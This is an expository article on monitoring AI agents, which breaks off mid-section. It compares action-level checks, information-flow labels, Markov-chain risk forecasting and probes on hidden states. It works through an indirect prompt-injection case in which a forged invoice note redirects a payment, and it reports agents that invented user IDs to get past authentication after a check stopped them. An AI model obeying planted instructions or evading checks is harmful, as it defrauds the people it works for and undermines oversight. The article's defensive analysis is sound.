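# Monitoring the internal state of AI agents across turns as an alternative to action-level security controls

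## Agents, their states and the limits of checking one action at a time

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools, for example to search a mailbox, edit a file, query a database or send a payment. It reads the result of each call before making the next. Most security controls for agents are action-level: they check one proposed action at a time and allow it, block it or pass it to a person. Some researchers propose monitoring the agent's state as well, or instead. Their monitors track what the agent has taken in, what it plans to do and what its language model is computing from one round of work to the next, to raise an alarm before the agent attempts a harmful call. The value of these monitors depends on whether the alarms come early and predict real harm, and on whether action-level controls already catch the same cases.

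### The agent loop

Agents work in a loop, and one round of the loop is a turn. Each turn starts when the language model receives its context, a single text that holds the user's request, the operator's standing instructions and a record of everything so far. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Software outside the model runs the tool and appends the result to the context, and the next turn begins. The full sequence of requests, reasoning, calls and results is the trajectory of the task, and the part that has happened so far is a prefix. *SafetyDrift* (2026), a paper on forecasting when agents become unsafe, writes the trajectory as τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T), where each a is an action and each o is the result the agent observed. In its experiments, T ranged from about 2 to 25.

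Lotfi and Karim (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, trace several kinds of attack to one root cause: the agent has no reliable separation between data and instructions. An email, a web page and the user's own request all reach the model as text in the same context. An attacker who can write to any document the agent will read can therefore plant instructions there, which is called indirect prompt injection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the result as an inversion of trust, because tool results deserve the least authority but feed back into planning as if they had it. Text the agent reads at turn 2 is usually still in its context at turn 20, and if the agent has copied planted instructions into a memory file, they can outlast the task.

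### An invoice with instructions in it

Suppose a small firm asks its accounts agent to process the month's supplier invoices and pay what is due. At turn 2 the agent opens an invoice from Northfield Paper, a genuine supplier. An attacker has written a note on the invoice, claiming that Northfield has changed banks and asking the reader to update its records. At turn 3 the agent stores the new account number in Northfield's supplier record. It spends the next five turns on other invoices. At turn 9 it calls the payment tool with two arguments, the name Northfield Paper and the amount £1,840. The tool looks up the account number in the supplier record and sends the money to the attacker.

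The firm's rules permit each of these calls. The agent may read invoices, update supplier records and pay registered suppliers up to £5,000. *SafetyDrift* formally describes this pattern as a trajectory that violates a safety property even though safe(aₜ | contextₜ) is true at every step t, where contextₜ is only the immediate context.

The case is invented, but others have built or encountered each of its parts. *GreyZone* (2026), a collection of attack scenarios for business agents, includes an invoice with a note intended to redirect a payment from the registered vendor to someone called Alice. In one run, the assistant chose Alice as the payee and filled in a payment method, then stopped to ask the user for confirmation because its standing instructions required it. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) documents a shopping agent that accepted a forged payment address and wrote it to its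 memory file. In a fresh session, the agent used that address for an unrelated order of a keyboard without opening the product page again. Real attackers have targeted agents too. In *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, Trent (2026) cites an October 2026 finding by the firm Sublime Security of fake invoices for about $88,000 that contained invisible text aimed at email-reading agents. The finding shows that criminals are trying the method, but not that they are making money from it.

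### Rules, guard models and human approval

Permission rules are the simplest action-level control. In an example from an article published by O'Reilly, the technology publisher, a procurement agent's rules cap invoice approvals at $50,000, restrict payees to an approved registry and require a person to approve anything above $10,000. If the agent proposes to approve an invoice for $1.2 million, ordinary code compares the amount with the limit and discards the call. Northfield's £1,840 would pass every rule in a set like this.

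Rule systems can be much more elaborate. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools. The software first rewrites disguised shell commands into plain form, then searches them for 42 risk patterns, applies 170 rules and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. Ambiguous cases can go to a language model judge, and the verdict defaults to review if the judge fails to answer. The verdicts were correct for 95.0% of 300 scenarios that Yang compiled.

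A guard model is a separate language model that reads each proposed call and labels it safe or unsafe, either in place of the rules or after them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses one in auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that permission rules are applied first, and a classifier then checks each tool call for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. The safety firm Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic misbehaviour. Anthropic strengthened it in response, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

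The third control is to ask a person, and the evidence for it is rather bleak. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts. To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor slip one plainly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers had none of their own code or money at stake, so the true gap may be smaller. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey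 of the field, cites the same complaint about fatigue from Perplexity, another company that sells agents.

Letting people write their rules in advance does not obviously help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a randomised study in which participants who wrote policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than participants who approved actions case by case. Only 16 people in that first sample wrote policies, and the interval for the difference runs from about 10 to 40 points. The case-by-case group still approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions it reviewed.

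Besides causing fatigue, approval prompts often omit the fact a reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes local violations, which a reviewer can see in the call and its arguments, from cumulative ones, which can be recognised only by relating the call to earlier events. In its example, which is close to Northfield's, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Injected text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable.

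Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers twelve approval decisions each, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact arguments lowered that to 43.3%, and adding the user's original restriction and a full log of events lowered it to 32.5%. With a screen that combined the relevant events into one statement of what the action would do, people approved 24.2%. This last reduction could be due to chance, since its interval includes zero. Most of the improvement came from showing people the arguments, the restriction and the history.

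### The case for deciding at the action

Someone who prefers action-level control can accept all of this and still conclude that the answer is better checks, written in code and given the history they need. The O'Reilly article argues well for writing the checks in code. Prompt injection is harmless until the agent acts on it. Recognising a disguised instruction is an open-ended problem, because the attacker may disguise it in any way, while comparing a payment with a limit has a definite answer. A deterministic check gives the same verdict on an action whether an attacker has deceived the agent, the agent has misread its task or the model has a hidden aim. The check doesn't depend on the agent's internal state, so an attacker can't get around it by manipulating that state. The article also says the check must be conventional software, because a second language model acting as judge could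 be deceived in the same way as the first.

Such a check is only as reliable as the information it uses. The article opens with the example of ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Researchers paid about five dollars for an expired domain that was still on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses, then had the agent send customer data there. A rule against unlisted destinations would have let the data through. Northfield's payment has the same problem, except that the agent itself corrupted the record the payment tool relies on.

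Information-flow control adds history, the second half of the argument, by attaching labels to data and carrying them forward from step to step. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists several such systems for agents, including CaMeL and FIDES. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules that FIDES follows. Each piece of data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). If the agent derives z from x and y, then z takes the join of their labels, written ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y. The join of T and U is U, so anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted. A second kind of label lists who may read the data, and the join of two such labels is their intersection. For example, if Ann, Bob and Cem may read x while Bob, Cem and Dee may read y, only Bob and Cem may read what the agent makes from both. Before each tool call,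 the system checks the labels on the context and the arguments against the policy for that tool. The policy for a consequential tool, such as a payment, may require that the agent decided to call it in a trusted context. If a call fails the check, the system refers it to a person or blocks it.

This approach stops the attack on the accounts agent without anyone looking inside the model. The invoice comes from outside, so its text is labelled U, and so is the context once the agent has read it. If the firm classes changes to supplier records as consequential, the attack stops at turn 3. Otherwise, it stops at turn 9, because the payment requires a trusted context. A payment made weeks later in a new session would also fail the check, provided the supplier database stores the label along with the number, which an ordinary database does not do.

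Honest invoices also carry U, because the label records where the text came from, not whether it is true. The accounts agent would therefore have to ask a person about each payment it makes after reading an invoice. FIDES reduces this problem by putting untrusted results into variables, which the planning model can pass to tools without reading their contents. If the contents must be read, a second, quarantined model reads them. Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, extend this approach with an agent named Prudentia. They tell the planning model what the labels and policies are, require it to justify opening a variable, and let it ask the user to endorse a document once instead of approving every call that follows from it. If a harmless email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user answers one question instead of ten.

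They measured the effect on AgentDojo, a public set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, by counting the approvals an agent needed across all the tasks it completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, an agent that had to ask about every consequential call needed 48.2 approvals on average over repeated runs. Basic information-flow control reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES to 18.8. With o4-mini, FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and Prudentia 19.2. The o3-mini agents finished 24.3% of tasks with no approvals when they ran without labels, 50.1% with FIDES and 59.1% with Prudentia. These are older, small models, but the mechanism does not depend on which model does the planning.

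The measure counts approvals only on completed tasks, so an agent that fails more often looks slightly better, and with o4-mini Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%). More seriously, the claim that no attack succeeds depends partly on the assumption that a person asked about a malicious call will refuse it. The testers in Anthropic's study mostly did not. They missed five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so asking fewer questions may not be enough, though it should mean more attention to each one. An endorsement is also riskier than an approval, because a user who endorses Northfield's normal-looking invoice turns the attacker's account number into trusted data.

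Hossain and colleagues provide the best measurement of how much history helps an automatic check. A monitor behind their approval screen records which files the agent made from which sources and compares each pending action with the user's restriction. It caught 86.2% of cumulative violations, compared with 60.0% without the links between files and 20.0% without any accumulated record. For one agent, letting the monitor block calls reduced the number of attack runs with unauthorised effects from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed harmless runs fell only from 104 to 100. The monitor needs complete records, however, and caught 63.8% when part of the event log was missing. These results support tracking state, but the state tracked here is a record of data kept outside the agent. The monitor doesn't read the agent's own account of what it is doing or the activity inside its language model.

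### Permitted steps that break a rule together

Labels cannot detect harm when every source is trusted. Lotfi and Karim give two examples of harm without an attacker. In the first, an agent scheduling capacity on a 5G network lowers, in small steps, the priority of a slice reserved for public-safety services. Each reallocation passes its local check, but together they cause the slice to miss its required recovery time. In the second, a hospital agent speeds up several discharges. Each is medically justified, but together they violate the care pathway's observation period.

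Information-flow control would allow every step in both cases. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees concern untrusted data, and that a model that hallucinates or misunderstands its task can do damage with trusted data alone.

Lotfi and Karim conclude that security has to move from checking actions to assuring whole trajectories. Their paper is a research agenda that sketches each example in a sentence or two, and nobody has built either system or counted how often such failures occur. Their description of existing runtime guards as stateless and confined to single actions is also too sweeping for 2026. Yang's software keeps a history for each session and looks for seven dangerous sequences, such as reading a file of secrets, encoding it and posting it to the web. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a check that accumulates the user's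 request, earlier actions and the data accessed, and that can defer a call when that context is unclear. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a guard, PolicyGuard, that reads the full conversation before it rules on a call. According to that paper, such guards lack a lasting record of where the workflow stands, and they start work only when the agent proposes a call that they guard.

A defender of action checks could reply here too that the check can include a counter of early discharges, or a clock for the public-safety slice, and refuse the call that would cross the limit. That may be enough for the hospital, but someone must have foreseen the rule and chosen the right quantity to count. Lotfi and Karim regard this as the unsolved part, because the rules are in long technical standards and the tools that translate such documents into checks cannot guarantee a complete translation.

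The network example is harder for action-level checks to handle. A check that refuses the last reallocation may come too late, because the earlier ones have already used up the time needed for recovery. It would help to measure the shrinking margin several steps before any single call becomes forbidden. This is the most direct reason to monitor where an agent is heading, and it doesn't depend on prompt injection or the inner workings of language models.

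### Three things called state

Writers on agent security use "state" to mean at least three different things, and a monitor that tracks one of them may miss what appears in another.

Explicit state describes the agent's situation in named variables. After turn 2, the accounts agent's explicit state might include "holds untrusted bank details: yes" and "payments made: 0". People choose the variables, and software updates them from recorded events. The description is easy to audit, but it leaves out anything its designers didn't think to name.

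The written plan is what the agent writes about its next steps, either in a formal list or in its reasoning. At turn 3 it might read: "Northfield has new bank details. I will update the record and pay the invoice with the others." Anyone can read the plan, but it may be incomplete or may not reflect what drives the next call.

Hidden state is the set of numbers the language model computes internally as it processes text. It exists whether or not the agent writes a plan, and it may contain information that the agent never puts into words. Reading it requires white-box access to the model, which companies that offer models over the internet usually don't give their customers.

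After turn 2 and before turn 3, the agent has opened the invoice and read a malicious instruction. Its explicit state now records this exposure, but not commitment, which is whether the agent is about to obey. The variable "holds untrusted bank details" has the same value whether the agent will ignore the instruction or act on it. A written plan or a hidden state could in principle distinguish the two cases.

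Three kinds of proposals use these objects. State-space monitoring tracks the agent's current state and where it is heading. Planning-layer introspection inspects a plan before the agent carries it out. Cross-turn coherence checks compare the agent's present aim, plan or beliefs with its task and its earlier turns.

| Proposal | What the monitor reads | What it could pick up in the invoice case |
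|---|---|---|
| State-space monitoring | Mainly explicit state; some versions follow hidden states over several turns | The agent holds untrusted bank details and a payment is among its likely next steps |
| Planning-layer introspection | The written plan, or hidden states just before a call | The agent intends to pay with the account number from the note |
| Cross-turn coherence checks | The task and earlier turns beside the present plan, aim or beliefs, as text or as hidden states | The task was to pay invoices, and the agent is now changing a supplier's bank account |

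Practical designs combine state monitoring with action-level controls. *AgentWard* (2026) describes a layered security architecture in which one layer checks changes to memory and other stored state for drift and inconsistency, another reviews the plan and chosen tools before anything runs, and a further layer checks the concrete action request.

People also seem to treat plans differently from actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference suggests that people read plans, but it is weak evidence about security because users may reject a plan for being clumsy rather than dangerous.

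### Probes, thresholds and scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a hidden state for each token, which is a vector of often thousands of numbers. The individual numbers may not mean anything to a person, but properties of the text, and of what the model is about to write, often correspond to directions in the vector space, so moving a hidden state along one of these directions strengthens the corresponding property.

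A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from the hidden state vector h. To train one, researchers collect trajectories labelled harmful or harmless and record h at a fixed point, such as the last token before a tool call. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score σ(w·h + b) is high for harmful cases and low for harmless ones, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights w are a direction in the space of hidden states. For a toy hidden state of three numbers, h = (1.2, 0.4, 0.6), with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum is 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 1 = 1.3, and the score is about 0.79.

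A score becomes an alarm only when someone sets a threshold. Take nine finished tasks:

| | Probe scores |
|---|---|
| Four harmful tasks | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Five harmless tasks | 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the probe flags three of the four harmful tasks and one of the five harmless ones, a catch rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but lowers the catch rate to 50%. Lowering it to 0.25 catches all four harmful tasks but raises the false-alarm rate to 40%.

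AUROC summarizes how well the scores separate harmful cases from harmless ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The table gives 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the harmful case scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The measure works for any monitor that returns a score, whatever its input.

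AUROC doesn't account for how rare harm is or how early a monitor detects it. If 10 tasks in 10,000 are harmful, a monitor with a 20% false-alarm rate raises about 2,000 false alarms while catching seven or eight harmful tasks. A monitor that scores finished trajectories can have an excellent AUROC and still be useless as a warning, because the payment has already been made. An early-warning monitor has to work from the steps taken so far, and its lead time is the number of steps, or the amount of time, between the alarm and the harmful action. For the accounts agent, an alarm at turn 3 gives a lead time of six turns.

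### Replacing action checks or adding to them

An alarm about an agent's state doesn't stop anything by itself. Something must then hold the next call, withdraw a permission or alert a person, and holding a call is an action-level control. Replacing action checks with state monitoring therefore means letting the state monitor decide when to intervene and removing the separate rules on calls.

Errico gives the main reason not to replace action-level rules with internal monitoring. The software that runs the loop takes in untrusted text, so it cannot serve as a dependable security boundary, but every harmful effect has to pass through a tool call, however agents and models change. A monitor that reads the agent's plan or hidden states gets its evidence from the part of the system that an attacker can influence. To replace the rules, it would need to miss harmful calls as rarely as they do,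 even when attackers know about it and adapt. A spending limit stops every payment above the limit, which a probe with an AUROC below 1 cannot guarantee.

A monitor has to do much less if it is added to the existing checks instead of replacing them. It has to catch some harm that the checks allow, warn earlier than they can, or show which of the accounts agent's many payment requests deserve a person's attention, all with a tolerable rate of false alarms. Its overall catch rate doesn't show whether it does this, because it may catch the same cases as the existing checks. In Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands and the testers stopped 143, but only 6 of those 143 had got past the classifier. Adding human review to the classifier would therefore have raised the total only from 937 to 943. A state monitor with an excellent AUROC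 could add just as little if a spending limit or a label on the data would have stopped the calls it flags anyway.

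## Forecasting unsafe states from an explicit model of the agent

A monitor can forecast how a run is likely to continue from an explicit state by counting how earlier runs continued from it. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) records an agent's runs, reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, and estimates from the counts how likely the current run is to stay safe. If that probability falls too low, the monitor intervenes, even if the agent has not yet proposed anything that a rule forbids.

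### From recorded runs to a probability

The designers start from the outcome they want to prevent. Wang and colleagues use the running example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. They write such requirements in computation tree logic, a notation for statements about possible futures. AG ¬unsafe means that on all paths (A), at every point (G), the system is not in an unsafe state.

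The predicates are yes-or-no statements about the agent and its surroundings, taken from the requirement. Here they are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". If φ₁, …, φₙ are the predicates and v is the full situation, the abstract state is s(v) = (φ₁(v), …, φₙ(v)), a string of n ones and zeros. Three predicates allow at most eight states. The designers remove combinations that cannot occur and transitions that are impossible, such as a crashed car going on to reach its destination.

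Each recorded run then becomes a sequence of abstract states, and learning is a matter of counting. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of times the recordings go from state i to state j, nᵢ the total number of departures from i, and kᵢ the number of states that can validly follow i. The estimated probability of moving from i to j is

P̂(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + kᵢα)

for valid transitions and 0 for all others. Wang and colleagues set α = 1. This adjustment, known as Laplace smoothing, stops a possible transition from getting a probability of zero merely because it never came up in the recordings.

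The states and their transition probabilities form a discrete-time Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one and not on how the agent got there. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state, or reachability probability, follows from a set of linear equations. Write h(s) for that chance. It is 1 in an unsafe state, 0 in any state from which no path leads to an unsafe one, and everywhere else

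h(s) = Σ P̂(s′ | s) · h(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The risk now is the average of the risks one step later, weighted by how likely each next state is. ProbGuard solves the equations with PRISM, a standard program for checking probabilistic models. It intervenes when the probability of staying safe, 1 − h(s), falls below a threshold θ, so a larger θ makes a stricter monitor.

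### The accounts agent as a chain

Suppose the firm's recordings give the accounts agent these transition probabilities:

| From | To reading | To holding untrusted bank details | To paying the attacker | To finishing safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Holding untrusted bank details | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The two equations are h(reading) = 0.2 × h(holding) and h(holding) = 0.3 + 0.2 × h(reading). Substituting the first into the second gives h(holding) = 0.3 + 0.04 × h(holding), so h(holding) = 0.3 / 0.96 = 0.3125 and h(reading) = 0.0625.

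If the firm tolerates at most a 0.25 chance of harm (θ = 0.75), the monitor lets the agent read invoices but stops it once the agent has the new bank details. In the Northfield case, the monitor stops the agent at the end of turn 2, seven turns before the payment and before any forbidden call.

Most of these alarms are false even if every number in the table is exact. Of 1,000 tasks, about 200 reach "holding", and the monitor stops them all. About 62 of those would have ended with a payment to the attacker, and the other 138 would have finished safely. No threshold can separate the two groups, because they are in the same state.

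Each state has one fixed probability, so the finished monitor is effectively a list of states in which to intervene, and here the list has one entry. A programmer could have written "stop when the agent holds untrusted bank details" without the chain, and information-flow labels would mark the same data. The chain is more useful when there are many states and only the agent's record shows which ones tend to lead to unsafe outcomes.

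### What the guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues prove that, given enough recordings, their method is probably approximately correct. If M is the true chain and M̂ the learned one, then with probability at least 1 − δ the two differ by no more than ε in the probability they give to staying safe. The proof requires the number of recorded departures from every state i to satisfy

nᵢ ≥ (1.1 · B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ′) · [¼ − (maxⱼ |½ − nᵢⱼ/nᵢ| − ⅔ε)²],

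where δ′ is δ divided by the number of states. Everything after the first factor is ordinary sampling error, and halving ε roughly quadruples the number of visits needed. B measures how much small errors in single transitions can grow over a run. Suppose an agent stays in one state for a long time, with a chance of 0.001 per step of moving to harm and the same chance of moving to safety. Its risk is 0.5. If the recordings put the first of those chances at 0.0005, the estimated risk drops to one third.

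The accounts agent has a low B of 1.25, because from either working state it has a 0.8 chance of finishing, well or badly, at the next step. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 375 visits to "holding". That state comes up about once in five runs, so the firm would need some 1,800 recorded runs. Even then, the true risk from "holding" could be anywhere from about 0.21 to 0.41, so the firm still couldn't be sure that the risk exceeds 0.25.

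The guarantee also depends on assumptions that recording more runs cannot ensure. The agent's real behaviour must be a Markov chain over the chosen states, the designers must know which transitions are possible, and the recorded runs must resemble those the monitor will be used on. Wang and colleagues state that the guarantee does not cover a poor choice of abstraction.

ProbGuard's experiments recorded 30 runs per task or scenario, fewer than its theorem requires. By the paper's own calculations, the household agent needs 530 to 100,000 runs, and the driving experiments need 185 to 1,016 even for a weaker guarantee that covers only the property the monitor checks. The case for ProbGuard therefore depends on its measured performance rather than on the theorem.

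### Experiments with household tasks and driving

The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old language model, in simulated homes from the SafeAgentBench benchmark. Wang and colleagues tried responding to an alarm either by stopping the task or by adding a warning to the agent's prompt.

| Response to an alarm | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
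| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Without a monitor, the shares of unsafe and completed runs add up to 100%, so every run apparently either became unsafe or completed its task. If so, stopping at θ = 0.9 stopped 94% of the runs that would have become unsafe and 82% of those that would have completed. At θ = 0.5, the figures are 47% and 31%. Joining the four stopping settings into a curve gives an AUROC of roughly 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

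Warning the agent worked much better than this weak prediction would suggest. Each warning includes the rule at risk, the current state and the transition that makes harm likely, and the agent then decides what to do. These warnings reduced unsafe runs by 65% and kept 80% of completions. A false alarm does little damage because the agent can reconsider and carry on.

Wang and colleagues did not test a fixed safety reminder repeated at every turn, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the forecast. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied guardrails that use a world model, a learned simulator of an action's consequences, and found that safety gains could persist when the predictions were corrupt. Agents also committed violations after predictions that the researchers had verified as locally correct. A warning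 may work partly by making the agent more cautious, regardless of what the warning predicts.

The driving experiments used Apollo, a self-driving system built from neural networks and hand-written control logic, with no language model. They test the forecasting method but provide little evidence about language-model agents. The monitor raised an alarm beforehand in all seven scenarios that ended in a collision or traffic violation. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe runs, and its average lead times ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, with a median of 6.22. Three were under a second, and the shortest was less than the tenth of a second the monitor needs for its calculation. The false-alarm rate was 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7, the setting that produced the paper's longest lead time, 38.66 seconds.

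### Choosing the predicates

In both domains, experts chose the predicates. The code for each abstraction was only 200 to 250 lines, but writing it required knowing beforehand which facts mattered. Traffic law identifies many of those facts for a car, but an office agent has no comparable set of rules, and its designers may not think to track supplier bank details until after the first fraud.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that specification, the writing of formal requirements, is the bottleneck for the whole field. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated plain-language planning problems into a formal language with valid syntax 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of the results had the correct meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. Newer models may well do better, but a monitor with the wrong definition of "unsafe" can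 give a precise, low estimate of risk when the real risk is high.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a competing method, gives some idea of what ProbGuard loses without hand-made predicates. The team re-implemented ProbGuard for coding and customer-service agents, using only the type of the latest action as the state, and used it to predict task failure rather than harm. Taking the best of 20 configurations for each dataset, they reported AUROCs from 0.525 to 0.723, with a mean of 0.641. Their own method, which averaged 0.817, also groups moments by the latest action but adds message lengths, error rates and a measure of how surprising each step is. Action types alone would not help in the Northfield case, because the agent opens an invoice, updates a record and makes a payment whether the change of bank is honest or forged.

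Other researchers derive the state from logs. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) builds the abstraction automatically from an agent's execution traces, using decision trees to find the predicates. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to summarise actions and observations, then learns a Markov chain, and demonstrates the method on agents that do penetration testing (authorised hacking). In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026), the learned state for a household search task includes the agent's location, the places it has searched and what it is carrying. For two other families of tasks, the learned state stayed close to a plain list of recent events, so logs don't always yield a compact summary. Learning from logs also favours distinctions that the logs contain, so "holds untrusted bank details" will seem unimportant if no recorded invoice was forged.

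Each predicate added as a precaution doubles the number of possible states. Five predicates allow 32 states, and ProbGuard then takes less than 50 milliseconds per decision if it has calculated the probabilities in advance. Twenty predicates allow more than a million states, nearly all of which have no recorded visits.

Some predicates are uncertain, such as the output of a detector for personal data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the probability of a violation that holds however the errors are correlated. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of forged bank details, and a payment goes through only if both miss. If their errors are independent, 0.25% of forgeries get through, but if they miss the same forgeries, 5% do, so a safe limit must be at least 5%.

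### When the present state is not enough

The chain for the accounts agent gives "reading" a risk of 0.0625, whether the agent has just started or has just saved the attacker's account number. In the Northfield case, the agent saves the number at turn 3 and then works on ordinary invoices for five turns. If "holding" refers only to the document currently open, those five turns count as "reading", and the estimated risk falls back below the threshold even though the corrupted record remains and the payment is still to come.

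The remedy is to add another predicate, "a supplier record contains details from an untrusted document", which stays true until someone verifies the record. ProbGuard handles deadlines in a similar way. When a driving rule requires the car to stop within ten seconds of a yellow light, a counter starts at 100 control cycles and counts down, and the chain's state combines the abstract state with the counter's value. Putting history into the state makes the Markov assumption more plausible but spreads the same recordings over more states. Some designs instead keep a ledger of past events, and others estimate risk from the model's hidden states.

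Designers can test the Markov assumption. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that fits one model that predicts the next state from the present state and another that uses the last two, then compares them with a score that rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters. A second test checks whether the chain predicts how long runs take to succeed. Chains for all seven agent frameworks in a controlled study passed the second test on runs held back from fitting, but the paper leaves testing on raw traces from standard coding and customer-service benchmarks to future work. Wang and colleagues list the Markov assumption as a primary threat to their results and report no test of this kind.

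Across five datasets of real traces, Cho and colleagues found that the latest action leaves an average of 0.93 bits of uncertainty about the next one, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Their best model, which uses up to seven earlier actions, reduces this to 0.73, so earlier actions add useful information. Yet when they gave their failure predictor one more step of context, its mean AUROC fell by 0.021. A coarse state may therefore be enough to forecast how a run ends, even if it is too coarse to predict the next step.

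### Situations missing from the recordings

In the two coding-agent datasets that Cho and colleagues examined, 82% of runs followed a sequence of actions that no other run shared. A chain can still handle such runs because only the individual transitions have to be familiar, and one with 25 states could replay almost every step of coding runs that were not used to build it. For the same reason, an adversarial run made of familiar transitions can pass as normal, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge.

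Rare harm is harder to forecast. Suppose the firm's recordings contain 300 departures from "holding", all after genuine changes of bank and none leading to a payment to an attacker. With three possible next states, smoothing puts the chance of such a payment at 1/303, or about 0.3%, so the monitor raises no alert when the first forged invoice arrives. The 0.3 in the worked example depends on how many invoices were forged during recording and how often the agent obeyed them. Attackers can change the number of forgeries at will, and a new version of the language model can change how often the agent obeys them. The firm could stage attacks to supply the missing data, but the estimated probability would then depend on how many it staged.

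ProbGuard's learning algorithm collects its states from the recorded runs, so a combination of predicates that never occurs in them is missing from the chain. If the designers add that state by hand, smoothing gives every permitted next state the same guessed probability, because the recordings contain no transitions from it to count.

Interventions create unfamiliar situations too, because an agent that has just been blocked may try something it never did in the recordings. A review by Dantas and colleagues describes a study of customer-service agents in which a safety check stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication, and others found different unsafe routes. This is only one study, and the review rates the certainty of most of the field's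 main claims as very low, but the study shows why a chain fitted to unmonitored runs may fail just after its first alarm.

### State-Aware Runtime

ProbGuard observes the agent's state from outside. *State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that the runtime, the software around the language model, should control that state. The runtime keeps the authoritative record of the task and the agent's memory, and the model can only propose changes. A simulator projects where candidate actions may lead, evaluators discard the worst candidates, and the runtime commits one step before the cycle repeats. If a committed step turns out badly, the runtime reverses it or compensates for it.

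Under this scheme, the new account number at turn 3 would be a proposal, and the runtime could hold it until someone had checked with Northfield. If someone discovered the forgery later, the runtime would have to restore the supplier record as well as the context and memory the model uses for its next proposal. Otherwise, the agent might read the attacker's note and suggest the same change again.

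The proposal is conceptual and leaves a working version of the current design and a benchmark to future work. Its simulator would also have to predict several steps ahead, and Zhao and colleagues found that world models predict safety much less reliably over longer horizons.

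## Checking written plans and reasoning before the agent acts

The accounts agent's written plan might show whether it is about to use the untrusted bank details, which its explicit state does not show. A monitor can obtain a plan before the agent has read any outside text and compare every later call with it. An attacker can't influence that plan, but it goes out of date as the task proceeds. The monitor can also read the agent's current reasoning and check whether it justifies the next call. That reasoning is up to date, but the agent writes it after reading the attacker's note, which may have influenced it.

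### Plans made before any outside text arrives

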